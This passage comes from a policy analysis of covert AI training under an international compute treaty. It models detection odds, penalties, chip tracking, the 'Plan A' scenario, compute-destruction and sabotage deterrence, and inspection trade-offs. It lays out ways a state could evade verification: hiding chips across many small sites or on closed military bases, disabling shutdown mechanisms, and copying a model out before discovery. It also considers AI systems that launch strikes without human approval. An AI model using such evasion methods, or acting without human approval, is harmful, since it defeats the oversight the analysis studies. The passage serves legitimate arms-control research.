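China's military purchases are direct evidence that armed forces want such models. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents from the past three years, finds that China's armed forces are buying advanced American chips, as well as AI models trained on American chips or distilled from American models (trained on their outputs). These purchases also show that an army can get a useful model without training one. If the models a treaty permits are good enough for most military work, a state gains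 more from obeying the treaty and less from a secret training run.

The value of a hidden model depends on whether the lead it gives lasts. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, considers an agreement under which the US and China would declare all large training runs to each other. Both gain from the warning if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. But if a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring. In the formula, the value of the hidden model, Vc, then becomes so large that no realistic premium would deter the state from training in secret.

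### A penalty that rivals have to impose

A treaty partner can't confiscate a model in another country. Even an attack on the data centre may come too late, because the trained parameters fit on a few disks that the state can copy and store elsewhere. The share of the model's value that a state loses on discovery, f, is therefore close to zero unless its rivals act during training. That leaves the penalty, S, and the rivals may decide not to impose it. Writing d for the chance that they act on a discovery:

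Expected penalty = p × d × S

If the rivals have an even chance of finding the run and a one in five chance of acting if they find it, a $100 billion penalty has an expected cost of $10 billion. The full penalty is half a per cent of one year's output for a $20 trillion economy.

The next table gives the highest chance of punishment (p × d) at which hiding is still worthwhile, for fourteen sites joined by slow links and a premium of 116%. The gain is the value of the hidden model minus the value of obeying, before subtracting the extra cost of secrecy. The gains and penalties are illustrative.

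| Gain from hiding | Penalty of $10 billion | Penalty of $100 billion | Penalty of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 38% | 4% | 0.8% |
| $20 billion | Always pays | 19% | 4% |
| $100 billion | Always pays | 99% | 20% |

In the middle row, doubling the cost premium from 116% to 232% would lower the tolerable chance only from 19% to 18%. For a firm under a training cap, raising the premium from 50% to 136% cut it from 24% to 10%. A rule that makes hiding more expensive therefore does little to deter a state that expects a large security gain, unless the rule also prevents the state from getting enough chips.

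The end of the agreement may be the most likely penalty, since any party can impose it by walking away. The size of this penalty depends on how long the state expects the agreement would otherwise last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives two discouraging precedents. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to the last one's suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a state thinks an agreement has an even chance of collapsing within any ten years, it would expect only about thirteen years of protection over the next thirty. Losing the agreement would then be less than half as large a penalty as if the agreement were certain to last all thirty years.

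### Three secret weapons programmes

Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s, while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Its main method used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had built during the Second World War and then dropped because other methods cost less. They used enormous amounts of power, but Iraq could build many of the parts itself and so avoided export controls. It had spent billions of dollars without making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the work. A state that trained AI on less efficient domestic chips to stay off a register would be making a similar trade.

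Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows how secrecy limits the size of a plant. Iran built it inside a mountain and planned it for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with about 50,000 at its main plant at Natanz. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009, before it was running. Sanctions followed, but the heaviest penalty came sixteen years after the exposure, when American aircraft bombed the site in 2025.

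The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this, but Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to describe the programme to them from the inside, did not defect until 1989. If 30,000 people worked on it for fifteen years, that was one such defection in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, the 1,140 person-years of research staff time in the reference run would carry a 0.25% chance of exposure, compared with the 68% calculated for a firm. The Soviet Union kept its borders closed, so this is an extreme case, but it supports Rahman's low rating for informants against states. Britain and the United States responded by pressing Moscow in private, which suggests that d can be small even for a serious breach.

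### Why the limit may be the number of chips

A large number of chips that nobody has recorded is harder for a state to get than money. *The H20 Problem*, an article on chip exports by the American think tank IFP, quotes the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying that money had never been a problem for the company but bans on chip shipments were. The article also reports that three Chinese firms had ordered more than $16 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough for export to China at the time. If companies could raise that sum, a government could raise more.

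#### Plan A

The most detailed public analysis of this limit is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A, and the group stresses that it is not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way. They publish all AI research, let companies in many countries catch up, and put off superintelligence until 2040.

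Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the deal would handle cheating. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through customer records and by locating large data centres, then move them to sites that both sides audit. The AI Futures Project expects this tracing to account for 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and devotes them to the most dangerous military AI it can build. The project calculates that China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

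Plan A's supplement on covert projects, quoted in a comment under the post *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that the US carries out its side of the plan competently and that China begins a competent diversion a year before the deal. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

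In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. One reason this is below the median of 1.5 million may be that the median does not allow for detection, as a reply under the post notes.

By the standards of a training treaty, 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of compute. They could complete the reference run in 26 days, or fourteen such runs in a year, for a total of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP. That total is 4,000 times the level at which the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would ban a run. The reference run's site would cost an estimated $4.7 billion, so five such sites would cost about $24 billion, a large sum but one a major power could afford.

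The hidden project would still be far behind the open ones. If half the world's chips were used for AI research, open developers would have 200 times as much computing as the hidden project, and in the scenario, progress comes mainly from growth in computing. The AI Futures Project deliberately designed the plan to hold algorithms back, because a covert project can use better algorithms as soon as someone publishes them but still has to obtain its own chips.

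#### A decade in hiding

A secret project that takes more than ten years also gives rivals more than ten years to find it. Sites for 500,000 chips would draw about 655 megawatts at peak, so a state would need at least 66 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts. If rivals had a 0.01% chance of finding any one site in a month, they would have an 8% chance of finding at least one in the first year and a 55% chance over ten years. With a monthly chance of 0.1%, they would almost certainly find one within ten years. These figures assume that searches are independent, and a state could lower the chance of discovery by putting the chips on military bases that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

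The chips would also wear out. At the earlier estimate of four to sixteen years for half the chips to fail, a project that started with 500,000 would have between 90,000 and 320,000 after a decade if rivals could stop it from getting new ones.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's total AI computing. That implies a total of about 2 million, so hiding 500,000 today would take a quarter of the country's AI computing away from its companies and laboratories. The share would be smaller by 2029 if China's total kept growing.

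#### Reasons to doubt the decade

The estimate of more than ten years depends on the hidden project having no better methods than everyone else. In Plan A, researchers may study dangerous new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international body, the Consortium, then decides which ones developers may not use. A covert project would therefore know all the banned techniques. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a cheat could gain a large advantage almost at once by using them.

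A reader of the post on open questions raises a different objection, that the median hidden stock could run 1.5 million simulated people. An H100 performs roughly one quadrillion operations per second, which the reader takes to be enough to simulate a human brain. Nobody knows how to write such a program, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. The objection still matters because the analysis assumes that progress depends on how much computing a project has compared with others. A hidden project loses a race under that assumption, but it might succeed if a fixed amount of computing is enough.

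The date of the deal matters for the same reason. In a reply to another comment, the project warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, because a hidden project would have those systems from the beginning.

### The threat to destroy data centres

Plan A tries to deter open defection with a threat that the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China. China would build its data centres in Canada under the same conditions. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

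In the break-even formula, this would make S enormous, since a country would lose most of its computing. Forethought gives reasons to expect a much smaller effect. In the scenario, the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. Progress that would otherwise take a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Detection might take days, which might be long enough for a cheating state to finish, or at least to copy its model and methods to a safe place.

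Destruction could also be slow, because the cheating state could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance and send troops to defend its data centres. Once a third country could break out, the US could no longer destroy every rival's data centres itself and would have to rely on China to act.

Forethought worries most that the other side would choose not to act, which means a low d in the formula. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, a country that punishes a cheat can expect to lose its own data centres in return, so the same fear discourages the punishment. Preventing a quick recovery would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

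Forethought's figures imply that the threat would be more believable from the US than from China. In 2040, the US would have 35% of the world's computing and China 20%. Each country also stores some chips out of reach of attack, in proportion to its computing before the deal, so the US has 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's computing from more than half of the US total to a tenth of it. Punishing a breach by either country would strengthen the US relative to China.

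Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could attack data centres without human approval whenever they detected a breach. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm would then trigger the same attack as a real breach. With an illustrative 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 10%.

Forethought leans towards the alternative of no longer building chips and chip factories and letting capabilities grow slowly through software. There would then be less computing power for anyone to seize in a breakdown. The main drawback is that better software can leak to covert projects. Forethought thinks developers could limit this with stronger security, methods that work only at large scale, and software that runs badly on any hardware but their own.

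### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can also act against a rival's project without a treaty. Proposals for a system of "mutual assured AI malfunction" assume that a state close to dominance in AI endangers every other state, whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it. The others would therefore threaten to disrupt its project, with anything from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on the data centre.

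Sabotage that degrades a hidden run raises its cost premium. If it wasted a third of the run's computing, the hardware and electricity terms in the cost formula would both rise by half, and the premium for a single site using diverted chips would go from 8% to 43%. That wouldn't deter a state by itself, but it would delay the model, and a project with a fixed stock of chips can't make up for lost computing by buying more.

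A threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of mutual destruction because carrying it out harms the saboteur much less and requires no public proof. A government that suspected a secret run might damage it on evidence too weak to persuade an international body. But a saboteur needs to know where the run is, so the threat works better against large declared sites than against small hidden ones. It gives states another reason to hide even lawful projects, which makes any treaty harder to verify.

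### How much doubt a treaty can bear

No inspection system will account for every chip, so treaty partners have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. The War on the Rocks article compares this with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the US wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three, partly because inspections could also be used for espionage. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty rather than technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

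If each inspection had a 10% chance of exposing a violation (an illustrative figure), three inspections a year would have had a 27% chance of exposing it, and seven would have had a 52% chance. Either number would deter a state in the middle row of the penalty table, with a gain of $20 billion and a penalty of $100 billion, if its rival were sure to respond. If the rival would respond only half the time, the chances of punishment would be 14% and 26%, and only seven inspections would deter the state.

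Inspectors can't raise p as far as they like, because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying also exposes weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer this as an explanation of why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when satellites and other distant sensors can't show whether a state is complying, and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

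Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI computing falls between the two. A data centre is a large industrial plant that needs power and cooling, but the same chips may serve a company's products, an intelligence agency and a secret weapons project. A rival could learn from records of chip use how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Each side also has to worry about what better AI might infer from the stored records years later.

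Inspections affect two terms in the break-even formula. They raise p, the chance of punishment, which makes hiding less attractive, but they also lower Vd, the value of obeying, because inspectors may learn the state's secrets. If stricter inspections raised the chance of punishment by five percentage points against a $100 billion penalty, hiding would become $5 billion less attractive. But if the state also expected the inspectors to learn secrets worth $6 billion, the stricter regime would make cheating, or leaving the treaty, more attractive overall. The article therefore argues that monitoring systems should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. It describes whether this is possible against a capable rival state as still conjecture.

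*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay Panda wrote with James McKeon, draws on their experience with nuclear weapons policy. They note that writers on AI tend to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is civilian, while the parties to an arms control treaty check each other's compliance. Arms control checks range from very intrusive inspections, as under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to the entirely remote sensors of the nuclear test ban. Panda and McKeon argue that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and that governments should not assume the worst whenever they are uncertain about a rival.

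A useful standard for AI is the goal of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time for others to respond. For a training treaty, the equivalent quantity would be the smallest hidden stock of chips that would let a state overtake the permitted developers before anyone found it. If the AI Futures Project is right that a state with even 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to do so, a treaty could tolerate considerable doubt about unaccounted-for chips, provided inspectors had a good chance of finding them within ten years. The treaty could tolerate very little doubt if a fixed amount of computing is enough for a breakthrough.

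The tolerable share of missing chips also shrinks as the world's stock grows. If the stock grew a hundredfold and inspectors lost track of 1.4% of it, the missing chips would outnumber the entire original stock. New chips should be easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the factory, but the tracking would have to be far more accurate than the supplement's upper estimate for existing chips.

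### Firm and state compared

| Item | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Normal price under today's laws; a mark-up under a chip register | Normal price for chips diverted before a treaty; a mark-up afterwards, or less efficient domestic chips |
| Electricity | Own generators, or an ordinary data centre and a false declaration | The public grid |
| Staff factor (c) | 1.1 to 1.6 | About 1.25 |
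| Borrowing | May pay extra interest for secrecy | Usually the lowest rates in the country |
| Premium, one large site, experiments hidden too | About 50% | About 8% with diverted chips, 38% with purchased ones |
| Value of the model | Mostly revenue, which is hard to earn in secret | Mostly security, which secrecy hardly reduces |
| Who might expose it | Staff, auditors, banks, inspectors | Foreign intelligence agencies, inspectors, a rare defector |
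| Loss of the model (f) | Up to all its value, if the authority acts early | Close to none, unless rivals act during training |
| Penalty (S) | Fines up to the firm's assets, prison for managers, lost reputation | Sanctions, sabotage, attack or the end of the agreement |
| Chance of punishment after discovery (d) | High, if the authority can prove the offence | Uncertain, because punishment also hurts the punisher |
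| Main limit on the project | Money and the risk of discovery | The number of chips it can hide |
| Most effective countermeasure | Better detection under a cap; larger fines under a reporting law | Tracking chips before a treaty starts, and a response that rivals would really carry out |

Some covert developers would fall between the two columns. A company that trained a forbidden model with its government's quiet approval would need to earn revenue, but it would have little to fear from local auditors, police or informants. A treaty that punished only the company would rely on a government that did not want to enforce it. The treaty partners would have to treat the training run as a breach by the state, and they would first need evidence that its government knew.
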